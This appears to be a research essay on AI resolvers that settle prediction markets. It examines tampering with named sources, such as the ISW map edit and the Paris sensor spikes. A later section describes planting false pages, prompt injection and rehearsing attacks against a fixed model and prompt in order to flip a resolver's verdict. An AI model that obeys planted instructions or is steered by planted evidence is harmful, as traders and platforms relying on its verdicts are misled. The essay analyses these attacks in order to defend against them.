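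The benefit of reading documents separately may also be fragile. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) tested a related method on conflicting Chinese and English documents. The method beat a single model call on the original test, but a simple program with fixed rules got a perfect score because the documents followed such regular templates. *X-MADAM-RAG* then rewrote the documents in more natural language, and the method did worse than a single call. The weak point was extracting the right claim from each document, which any method must do before it can compare the claims.

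There is less evidence from actual resolvers. Bosse and colleagues report that two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 of their 1,499 questions, while each disagreed with a third agent, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102. Prompt wording therefore seems to change some verdicts, although these disagreements could have had many causes besides conflicting sources.

An instruction to trust credible sources would not have helped in the shutdown market, because the newspapers that reported the signing on 12 November were credible and correct. The prompt would have to tell the model to find the named source first and ignore better-known pages that answer a different question. Even then the model might not comply, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro on the question about road-safety grants.

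## What happens when someone tampers with the named source?

The errors described so far were accidents, but someone with money on a contract can also cause an error on purpose. They can change the event, the record of the event, or how the resolver interprets the record. To change the event in the question about rain in Los Angeles, they would have to make it rain. To change the record, they could pour water into the rain gauge behind Weather Underground's figure. To change the interpretation, they could publish pages that steer the model to the wrong answer.

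Reading more carefully helps only against that last kind of attack. If the figure on the page is false, a resolver that finds the right page and applies the rules perfectly still returns the answer the attacker wanted. If the attacker has changed the event itself, the answer the attacker wanted is also the correct one.

### A red intersection in Myrnohrad

In November 2025, Russian troops were on the outskirts of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture one road intersection there by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 15 November. The contract's named source was an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Under the rules, as copied on Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the intersection counted as captured if any part of it was red on the map by the deadline.

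The intersection turned red on the map, although nothing else indicated that Russian troops had reached it. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that the contract settled as Yes. The red was gone by the next morning. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, some traders stood to profit by up to 33,000%, equivalent to paying about 0.3 cents for a contract that pays $1.

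*Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology*, which ISW published on 17 November 2025, called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised for it. ISW said the edit was made on the night of 15–16 November, was gone before the normal working day began, and was never part of its assessment. The statement didn't mention betting, but ISW later told reporters that it "strenuously objects" to people using its maps to settle bets.

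On 18 November, ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and a single unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the employee had been fired. ISW has not confirmed this, and nobody has published evidence that the person who made the edit had bet on the contract or knew someone who had. Traders are also suspicious of an earlier change to the map, which showed Russia taking a railway in Kupiansk on 29 October when two rival maps did not. But front lines are hard to establish, so that could have been an honest difference.

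Accounts of the timing also conflict. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the town changed hands on the map just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington and about 18 hours before the deadline. ISW gives a much later time, the "night of November 15-16", which runs past midnight. An edit that appeared after midnight would have been too late to count under the contract's rules.

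The amount bet is also uncertain. News reports put it at $1.3 million, but Struct shows only $289,000 for this contract, so the larger figure may include contracts on Myrnohrad with other deadlines. The headline of Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025) mistakenly presents the $1.3 million as someone's profit.

Yes was probably the wrong verdict, even though part of the intersection was red before the deadline and any "subsequent loss of control" was irrelevant under the rules. "Temporary glitches or errors in the map" did not count either, and an edit that lasted hours and that the publisher disowned fits that description better than it fits a capture. But ISW's statement came two days later. A resolver reading the map on the night had no way to tell an unauthorised edit from a real assessment. When the red disappeared, it could have taken this for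 a Ukrainian counterattack, which it had to ignore under the rules.

### A thermometer and a war reporter

Someone outside the publisher may be able to corrupt a record where the measurement is taken. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, instruments at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which supply the daily temperature for Paris, recorded a sharp rise and then a quick fall. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that Polymarket users had placed winning bets on both spikes. Betting on each day was more than double the usual volume for Paris that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

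Météo-France, the national weather agency, inspected the station and complained to the police about tampering. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. These findings are stronger evidence of tampering than a lucky bet, but the tampering is still only alleged. A resolver that copied the day's high from the agency's page would have matched its source even if tampering had made the reading false.

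When the named source is a news report, an attacker can target the reporter. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. A Polymarket contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day did not count intercepted missiles, so traders who had bet on No needed the explosion to have come from the falling debris of an intercepted missile. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes the death threats that followed.

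Strangers first wrote to Fabian, politely asking for a correction. Then a forged screenshot circulated in which he seemed to agree that the missile had been intercepted. A man who admitted to betting on Polymarket offered another journalist, an acquaintance of his, a share of his winnings to get the report changed. Finally, someone calling himself Haim threatened Fabian's life, named his neighbourhood and relatives, and wrote of a $900,000 loss. Fabian didn't change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

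In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), Fabian recalls thinking of changing the wording because "it doesn't really matter", then realising that the bettors would come back with more demands. If he had changed it, a careful resolver would have been more likely to get the answer wrong than one working from an old copy, because a resolver would normally be right to prefer a corrected article to the original.

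The money at stake also grew after the event. It was about $200,000 at the end of 10 March, and traders bet another $7 million while the settlement was in dispute. Fabian gives a total of over $14 million. The missile had already landed by then, so traders could influence only the reports and the people who would judge them.

Wikipedia seems an easier target, since almost anyone can edit it. There appears to be no confirmed case of a bettor changing a Wikipedia page to influence a verdict, though a false edit that lasted ten minutes could easily go unnoticed. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page with the time of each change, so a resolver can check when a decisive sentence was added.

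### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

An attacker can change the event itself when the contract depends on a market price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. A Chainlink price feed settles the contract automatically, without a language model. A trader who holds the contract can buy or sell enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to move its price across the starting level.

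After the contract launched in February 2026, the gap between purchases and sales on the exchange Binance jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was about 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was still close to even, when pushing the price is most likely to decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a reaction to real news would have lasted.

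Dai and colleagues then labelled about 1,600 windows as manipulated, the 10% with the most unusual late trading. When late trading in these windows went against a side that had been given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This comparison doesn't prove intent on its own, because a burst of trading moves the price whatever the motive. But hedging, the most obvious innocent motive, doesn't explain this pattern well. A trader offsetting a contract's risk would do so gradually, and would have almost no risk left to offset once the result was nearly certain.

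Dai and colleagues identify 821 of roughly 243,000 wallets as probable manipulators, with gains of $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months. They picked the wallets by their profits, so some may simply have been lucky.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling on an average price instead of the price at a single instant. From 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual trading largely disappeared. A group of 921 wallets, chosen by the same method, made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Their profits would have fallen somewhat anyway, because any group chosen for past winnings tends to do worse later. The remaining pushes against a favourite succeeded no more often than in normal windows, which is stronger evidence that the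 change worked.

### When tampering pays

All of these attacks can be described by one inequality. Suppose an attacker buys n contracts at an average price of c dollars, each paying $1 if the attack works, and let s be the probability that it works. Success brings a profit of n(1 − c) and failure a loss of nc, so the expected trading profit is sn(1 − c) − (1 − s)nc, which simplifies to n(s − c). Let B be the cost of the tampering, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. The attack pays on average if

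n(s − c) > B + qF

If the price was a fair estimate of the probability before the attack, s − c is how much the tampering raises that probability. Unlikely outcomes are attractive targets because their c is close to 0.

In an invented example, an attacker buys 100,000 contracts at 1 cent each, which pay $1 each if the attack succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, the expected profit is 100,000 × $0.49, or $49,000. A $10,000 bribe and a 10% chance of a $200,000 penalty bring the expected cost to $30,000, so the attack is worthwhile. If the attacker's own purchases drove the average price up to 25 cents, the expected profit would fall to $25,000 and the attack would lose money. Thin trading therefore gives small markets some protection, though the missile contract shows that a market can grow quickly once a dispute starts.

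Attackers' costs vary widely. For an employee who can already edit the map, B is close to zero and the deterrent is the risk of losing their job. The Bitcoin trader has to pay for each attempt to move the price, but can try again five minutes later. The penalty is also uncertain, especially when the attacker is anonymous and in another country.

### One source or several

When a contract names a single source, everyone knows where to look, and a resolver doesn't have to weigh conflicting reports. But an attacker also knows exactly what to corrupt. Whether adding sources helps depends on how the rules combine them. The table shows how many sources an attacker would have to corrupt if a contract used three.

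| Rule | To force a false Yes | To block a true Yes |
|---|---|---|
| One named source, two ignored | that one | that one |
| Any one is enough | any one | all three |
| Two of three | two | two |
| All three must agree | all three | any one |

The "any one is enough" rule protects against a false Yes less well than a single source does, because the attacker can pick the weakest of the three sources. Requiring two of the three changes the attacker's calculation most. In the illustration, the attacker would have to pay for two attempts and succeed at both, which has a 25% chance if the attempts are independent. The expected profit falls to $24,000 and the cost rises to $60,000.

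Using several sources offers protection against tampering, but sources can also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose three untampered sources are each independently wrong on 5% of Yes/No questions. The majority is then wrong on only about 0.7%, but requiring all three to agree leaves about 14% of questions without an answer. Real sources don't always err independently, and they can differ just because one publishes late, as in the shutdown market.

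Combining several sources adds little security if they follow one another. Chainlink's Bitcoin price combines many exchanges, but an attacker can move it by trading heavily enough on just one, because traders who profit from price gaps keep the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other.

The Myrnohrad contract had a backup source, a map by the Ukrainian project DeepState, but it could be used only if ISW's map was unavailable. During the edit, ISW's map was available but wrong, so the backup didn't apply. DeepState hadn't volunteered for the role, and Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that it objected when a betting dashboard used its map. Publishers who never agreed to settle bets have little reason to protect their pages from bettors.

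### Archived copies, waiting periods and corrections

An archived copy would expose a reporter's unannounced change to an old article, and a series of copies could show that an intersection was red for only one night. But a single copy from that night would have supported the false Yes.

A waiting period is more useful against a brief edit. Nasha Niva reports that Polymarket changed its rules after the Myrnohrad case. Under a later contract on a railway station, copied on Accrue's *Will Russia capture Kupiansk Vuzlovyi by*, red shading counts only if it lasts through ISW's next full daily update. Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Pokrovsk by January 31* has the same rule. This rule would have prevented the Myrnohrad payout, because the shading was gone before the next day's work began. ISW has also started marking its map as under revision or final, so a resolver can ignore a map that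 staff are still editing.

Waiting works only if someone finds the problem in time. News of the complaint about the Paris sensor came about a week after the second spike, so a one-day delay would not have helped. If trading continues during a long wait, as it did in the missile contract, new bets raise n and with it the reward for tampering. Polymarket could avoid this by halting trading while it waits.

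Correction rules cover what happens when a publisher withdraws information. The Myrnohrad contract excluded errors but set no period for finding them, and it paid out before ISW's statement. A better rule would delay payment for a fixed time and disregard anything the publisher disowns during that time. Traders need to see that rule before they bet, or it will draw the same complaints as Polymarket's clarifications. A former New York gaming commissioner told Mint that the result is "a rigged casino" when traders can't rely on the terms.

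A correction rule also gives attackers a new target. The people who threatened Fabian wanted a correction, and a rule that automatically accepted corrections would have rewarded them if he had issued one. The rule could require the publisher to explain what was wrong and cite evidence. ISW could easily do this for its map, but Fabian would have had to invent evidence that the missile was intercepted. A correction rule doesn't help with the Bitcoin contracts, because the published price was accurate.

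## Can planted pages and false reports mislead a resolver?

An attacker who can't tamper with the named source can still plant content, which means publishing or altering other web pages to change what a resolver concludes. This doesn't require an insider at a think tank or a trip to a weather station, but it is less certain to work. A false figure on the named source can decide a market by itself, whereas a false story elsewhere has to appear in the resolver's search results and then change its answer, even though the resolver may also find better pages.

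### Found, read, and believed or obeyed

Suppose the search returns the planted page with probability f, the extract given to the model includes the false part with probability r, and the model then changes its verdict with probability b. The attack works with probability f × r × b, which is one time in eight if each is 50%.

Because the three probabilities multiply, a defence needs to bring only one of them close to zero. A resolver that reads only the named source, for example, won't see pages planted elsewhere. Kota's system is more exposed because it passes general search results to the models without giving a government data release more weight than a speculative blog post.

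A retrieved page can mislead the model through false evidence or prompt injection. False evidence is an untrue claim about the world, such as a made-up report that a minister has resigned. A model that relies on it may apply the rules correctly and still return the wrong answer. Prompt injection is text in a retrieved page that the model treats as an instruction instead of as evidence. Such text can change the verdict without mentioning the minister. It can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the retrieved pages as text in the same input and can confuse the two.

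More true evidence helps against false reports, since twenty accurate reports can outweigh one false one. It helps much less against prompt injection, because a model that follows a planted instruction is no longer weighing the reports. Developers often limit the damage from prompt injection by restricting actions such as sending emails or making payments. Those restrictions help less with a resolver, because the attacker only wants to change the verdict.

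### Why obscure questions are exposed

In an early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested false evidence on systems that answer questions from a database of documents. Adding five malicious texts per question to a database of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time, and the defences the researchers tried were insufficient. The size of the database gave little protection, presumably because the planted texts compete only with the few others on the same subject.

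The 90% figure doesn't carry over directly to the web. The researchers put their texts straight into the database, while a real attacker needs a search engine to index a page and rank it high enough to be retrieved. The models tested are also at least two years old.

A planted page has less influence when it competes with more pages. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, calculates that if a model gives n sources equal weight, manipulating one of them can shift its probability by at most 1/n. That limit is 2.5 percentage points with 40 sources and 50 with two.

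This limit applies to a change in one existing source, but an attacker can also add new sources. If an attacker adds k planted pages to n genuine ones, the planted pages make up k/(n + k) of the evidence. Three planted pages are 5% of the evidence when there are 57 genuine reports and 75% when there is only one. Planted pages may have more influence than equal weighting implies, because the models Schuster and colleagues tested gave extra weight to repeated text.

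How easily a resolver can be misled depends on how many independent pages cover the deciding fact, and a market's trading volume is a poor guide to that. Gensyn suggests that obscure markets with hard questions also attract less money, which lowers the risk of manipulation. That is probably true on average, but a popular market can depend on an obscure fact. Thousands of reporters covered the war in Ukraine, yet very few could have said who held one intersection in Myrnohrad on a particular night.

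### A hot dog contest that never happened

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested an extreme case in early 2026 by publishing an article on his own little-read website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. He also invented some traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary described two of them by name.

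Nobody else had written about either subject, so no other source contradicted the false page. Germain doesn't say how many attempts failed, and two invented claims are too few to estimate a success rate. The test shows that one page on a minor site can be enough to mislead an AI system when a search finds nothing else.

A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published a ranking with herself at the top, but the chatbot she asked still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, an article exposing the hoax helped cause the chatbot to repeat it. A resolver could make the same mistake if it counts pages on a subject without checking what each one concludes.

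When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google no longer gave the false answer and said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. A correction like this protects later users, but it wouldn't help a market that had already paid out.

Companies already publish this kind of page to promote their products. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some type. In about 44% of cases, it cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. These pages may be accurate, but the finding suggests that a chatbot may not discount a source with an interest in the answer.

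### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most closely studied case of suspected planting is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish and translate Russian propaganda in bulk. According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives from the network in March 2025. Meduza reports that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers.

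McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, says the network published millions of articles so that AI models would repeat its claims. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. The claims could reach a model through its training data or through the pages it retrieves to answer a question. Retrieval matters more for a resolver, because most market questions concern events that happen after the model was trained.

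Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They think chatbots cite Pravda mainly because of data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. On 22 April 2025 they tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. They gave each chatbot every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

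Their main evidence is that only the specific prompts produced the citations. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five matched very specific claims found only in Pravda stories, and three covered broad claims that major outlets had already debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34 citations, and the other specific prompts produced 20. The broad prompts produced none in 96 answers. If the network had influenced the chatbots generally, its sites should have appeared in those answers too.

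This is reasonable evidence that thin coverage matters, but it comes from 13 prompts, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. Data voids can also make deliberate planting more effective, because a planted page has few others to compete with. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could create or target a void, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That argument doesn't apply to a bettor, who has one question in mind and can choose a market whose subject has had little coverage.

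They also find it reassuring that a chatbot repeats disinformation only if someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Ordinary users seldom ask such questions, but they are routine on prediction markets, because a good market question specifies a person, a threshold and a date.

Citations may also be a poor measure of influence. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported the false claim (13.5% of its 52 answers in each city), yet almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The others may have drawn on different sites that carried the same story, though Alyukov and colleagues can't fully rule out that the chatbots made something up. A reviewer who only checked a resolver's sources against a list of known propaganda sites could miss most such errors.

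### Why the measured rates range from 5% to 35%

Later audits have mostly found rates closer to NewsGuard's original figure. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026 the rate was above 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

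The newest test comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). Six chatbots with web access debunked the claim about three-quarters of the time.

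| Test | Questions | Chatbots | What counted against a chatbot | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda narratives | 10 | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts | 4 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 10 | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | 11 | Repeating the claim | over 28% |
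| NPR, July 2026 | 30, on 15 narratives | 6 | Anything short of a clear debunk | about 25% |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard's March audit for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. But the prompts can't explain the whole gap between the two studies' results, because Alyukov and colleagues reused five of them to get 160 of their 416 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from those five prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33%.

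Scoring probably explains some of the rest. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a false claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and it didn't publish its full prompts or scoring rules. NPR used a strict standard, counting an answer as a failure unless it opened correctly, examined the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that many of these "failed" responses gave useful context and that queries like NPR's are rare in normal use.

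An average across chatbots also depends on which ones it includes, and it can hide large differences between them. According to The Decoder, in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time, Gemini about 17%, and Perplexity almost half the time. Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier.

Audits also go out of date quickly because developers fix the failures that researchers publish. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, the company's search engine, Bing, stopped showing AI summaries for them. In an informal retest published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two claims from NewsGuard's prompts and linked to fact-checkers. The chatbots may have improved, or these two claims may just have become well known.

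Chatbots also refuse fewer prompts than they used to. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's finding that refusals fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% a year later. In 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of prompts and repeated false claims on 18%, so about 26% of their answers contained false claims. If they had answered the prompts they refused equally badly, the overall rate would have been 26%. The end of refusals could therefore account for about half of the rise from 18% to 35%. Web access may explain some of the remainder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access made chatbots more accurate on some prompts and helped spread falsehoods on others.

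### What the audits mean for a resolver

None of these audits tested a resolver or measured prompt injection. Kota did not test planted evidence either, which he lists as a limitation. He proposes adding synthetic false documents to the evidence at varying rates and measuring how much accuracy falls.

A resolver may be harder to mislead than a chatbot because its criteria can name a source, which gives it grounds to ignore everything else, and because its questions don't usually assume that the event happened. UMA's comparison with the market price would also catch some attacks on unlikely outcomes, but only while traders don't believe the false report.

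A false report published just before a market settles may have no correction yet for a resolver to find. In these audits, NewsGuard's researchers had already investigated and debunked the claims, so in many cases a chatbot could find a correction. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the models are trained on them, but that will be too late for a market that settles this week.

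Some false stories make claims that could be the subject of a market question. The Russian influence operation Storm-1516 spread a false claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Markets on whether a named politician said a particular thing are common, and UMA's bot already did relatively badly on them without any known planting. The answer may also depend on coverage in a local language. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, though these rates count refusals as well as false claims.

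A false report can also use a real outlet's name. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published the story, but pro-Russian websites had circulated a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. A resolver told to trust Le Point could fail in the same way unless it also had to find the report on the magazine's own site.

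Models can recognize unreliable reports. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT traced the reported numbers to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts and noted the lack of audited data. A resolver deciding whether the petition had passed some number of signatures would then have a reason to reject the reported figure, even if dozens of pages repeated it.

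### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, wrote the a16z crypto essay that describes the Venezuela and shutdown disputes. He proposes that a market's creator should choose the exact model version and prompt, and the sources the model may use. A blockchain would record these choices before trading begins, so traders could inspect them and stay out of the market if they objected. When the market closed, the same model would run with the same prompt.

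The main argument for this design is that a model has no money at stake and nobody can bribe it. UMA's voters often have money at stake. Gensyn cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, which found more than 300 disputes in the previous year in which a voter held a position in the disputed market. Nine wallets controlled nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes.

A fixed prompt would also stop a platform from changing the rules partway through, which was the complaint in the dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale. Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* likewise argues for committing in advance, because people can still influence how a market on the largest platforms resolves after traders have taken positions.

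Both publishers have a commercial interest in the idea. a16z crypto invests in crypto companies and has backed Gensyn, which is developing an oracle of this kind. Hall works with a16z's research lab and advises technology companies, startups and blockchain protocols.

When a resolver's model and prompt are public, an attacker can privately test which false reports would change the verdict and bet only when one does. In the earlier example, an attacker buys 100,000 contracts at 1 cent each and spends $10,000 on the attack. If a false report would work in one market out of ten and the attacker can't tell which, the expected trading profit, ignoring the risk of punishment, is 100,000 × (0.10 − 0.01), or $9,000, which doesn't cover the cost of the attack. If testing raises the chance of success to 80% in one chosen market, the expected trading profit is $79,000.

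An attacker who practices on the model can't control what the search will return on the day of settlement or what other people will publish before then. The model may also answer differently from one run to the next, as GPT-4o did on about a third of Wen and colleagues' disputed markets. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects to Hall's proposal for a related reason, arguing that AI judges will work only if their decisions are reproducible. Reproducible verdicts would let traders check that the platform ran the model honestly, but they would also make an attacker's practice runs more reliable.

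### Hall's replies

Hall doesn't discuss rehearsal, but he accepts that attackers could plant stories in the sources a prompt names. He considers this expensive with major outlets and possibly feasible with smaller ones, and recommends prompts that draw on diverse, redundant sources. His reply is good for a market whose prompt limits the model to a few large news organisations, but much weaker when the model searches the open web. Hall also argues that people can't easily edit a major model's outputs, yet Germain published one article and within a day had changed what two chatbots told users.

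His answer on training data is stronger, because an attacker who wants to influence what a model learns must act long before the market exists, without knowing whether the effort will succeed. Once a market's model is fixed, nothing published later can change the model's weights.

He also argues that a model's mistakes matter less if they are predictable, because traders can take them into account. This conflicts with his own complaint that prices in today's markets mix the probability of an event with guesses about how the platform will rule. If traders mark down a contract because its judge is easy to fool, the price no longer measures the probability of the event. Predictable mistakes are also the ones an attacker can exploit most reliably.

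A fixed judge is also harder to repair. Google and Microsoft could change their products after reporters exposed the failures. If someone finds a weakness in a fixed model on the second day of a six-month market, the platform has to leave the weakness in place or break its promise not to change the judge. The platform could keep the prompt secret until settlement and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint, which would later prove that nobody had altered the prompt. That would make it harder for attackers to practice on the judge, but traders would have to bet without knowing how the judge would read the rules.

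Gensyn recognises part of the problem. It warns that models' errors often follow patterns that people can learn, which makes an oracle cheap to attack in advance. Let ε be the judge's error rate and ε* the probability of the particular wrong answer that the attacker wants. With the best voting threshold for overturning the judge, the exposure is

ε*(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*)

Suppose a judge is wrong 8% of the time in a market with five outcomes. If its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong answers, ε* is 2% and the exposure is about 2%. If they all fall on the answer the attacker wants, ε* is 8% and the exposure is about 7.4%. In a Yes/No market, the errors can't be spread because there is only one wrong answer.

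Gensyn's definition of a neutral judge also has a gap, because a judge can believe a planted story and still count as neutral. The definition requires the verdict to depend only on the true answer and the state of the world, and not on who has bet what. But the state of the world includes the news, where a bettor can plant a false story.

A planted report can greatly increase the exposure under the voting rule. In Gensyn's example, a 5% error rate and a 95% supermajority give an exposure of just under 5%. If a planted report raises the chance of error in one market to 50% and the threshold stays at 95%, the exposure rises to 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, because the rule protects the verdict even when it is wrong.

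Gensyn suggests auditing a judge on historical questions with known answers and paying people to find its biases. Historical questions would reveal ordinary mistakes, but the search results for them probably contain few pages planted to deceive that judge. The auditors would have to add such pages, as Kota proposes, and count how many verdicts change.

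## What does a forced choice hide?

A resolver limited to Yes and No can return No for very different reasons, and an audit that only counts changed verdicts does not distinguish between them.

| Why the resolver answered No | Example | Chance that Yes is correct | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence against the event | The named source shows no rain that day | Close to zero | Nothing, the market can settle |
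| Balanced evidence | Two equally reliable reports contradict each other | About 50% | Someone to weigh the sources |
| No evidence, after a search that finds only 30% of such events | No news of additions to a sanctions list | About 23%, if 30% of such events happen | A better search |
| A void question | The agency never published the figure | Zero, and No isn't correct either | Annulment |

The same reasons can lie behind a Yes, but gaps in the evidence tend to lead to a No, as they did with the Glen Powell and S&P 500 questions. Kota's system can also return No because of a network fault. It takes a vote among three models and settles a tie as No, and a tie can occur only when a call to one model fails and the other two disagree.

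### Kota's case for a third answer

Kota required his models to pick an answer, using their "best judgment" when the evidence was ambiguous. He argues that this forced choice contributed directly to several of his system's failures, and he proposes letting each model abstain when the evidence is too thin. On the S&P 500 question, the models identified their evidence as only forecasts but still had to pick a side. They could report low confidence, but that wouldn't show whether the sources conflicted or didn't cover the event, and only the second problem calls for another search.

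Abstention would also change how the votes combine. If two models abstained and the third answered Yes, Kota would send the question to a person instead of letting one vote settle it. He thinks abstention could also expose some cases where all three models agree on a wrong answer, which now look the same as cases where all three are right. If even one model abstained, the mixed result would alert a reviewer.

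Kota hasn't tested this idea, and it works only if a model detects when it lacks evidence. On the Glen Powell question, the models had ten credible lists of hosts and no sign that anything was missing, so they would probably have answered No anyway.

The resolver built by Bosse and colleagues can annul questions, but it annulled only one of the three questions that the expert annulled, and its Gemini agents alone would have annulled no questions.

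This suggests that permission to abstain isn't enough, but the prompt did little to encourage abstaining. Bosse and colleagues asked the models to resolve questions as True or False, and mentioned annulment as a possible conclusion only in a separate field for weaknesses in the argument. They also asked for an argument strong enough to convince someone who had just lost money on the question and was looking for loopholes, such as getting the question annulled. A model could easily take that as a warning against annulling anything. Claude Opus 4.5 still annulled five questions, apparently with much the same prompt, so the choice of model matters too.

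### When should a resolver decline?

The answer depends on what a wrong verdict costs compared with an abstention. Let c be the probability that the resolver's best answer is correct, E the cost of a wrong verdict, and A the cost of abstaining, such as the delay and a reviewer's time. If a correct verdict costs nothing, answering has an expected cost of (1 − c)E. The resolver should therefore abstain when

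(1 − c)E > A, or 1 − c > A/E

If the penalty is 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, the resolver should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10%. Kota traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

The rule treats an empty search differently depending on what share of the events that happened the search can find. In the earlier example, the event happens in 300 of 1,000 questions and the search finds 30% of those events, so it comes back empty on 910 questions. Answering No to all 910 produces 210 false Noes and a penalty of 2,100, while abstaining on all of them brings a penalty of only 910. If the search finds 99% of the events, it comes back empty on 703 questions. Answering No to those produces three errors and a penalty of 30, while abstaining brings a penalty of 703.

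The threshold should also vary between markets. A manual resolution took Bosse and colleagues 13 minutes, which would cost $13 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour. At that cost, the resolver should send a question to a human when the chance of error is above 1.3% if a wrong verdict would do $1,000 of harm, but only when it is above 26% if the harm would be $50.

The confidence must also allow for the chance that the question is void. Suppose a model is 93% sure of Yes, assuming the question is valid, and 4% of similar questions turn out to be void. The chance that Yes is the correct verdict is then 0.96 × 0.93, or about 89%, which is just below the threshold.

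### Models that may decline but rarely do

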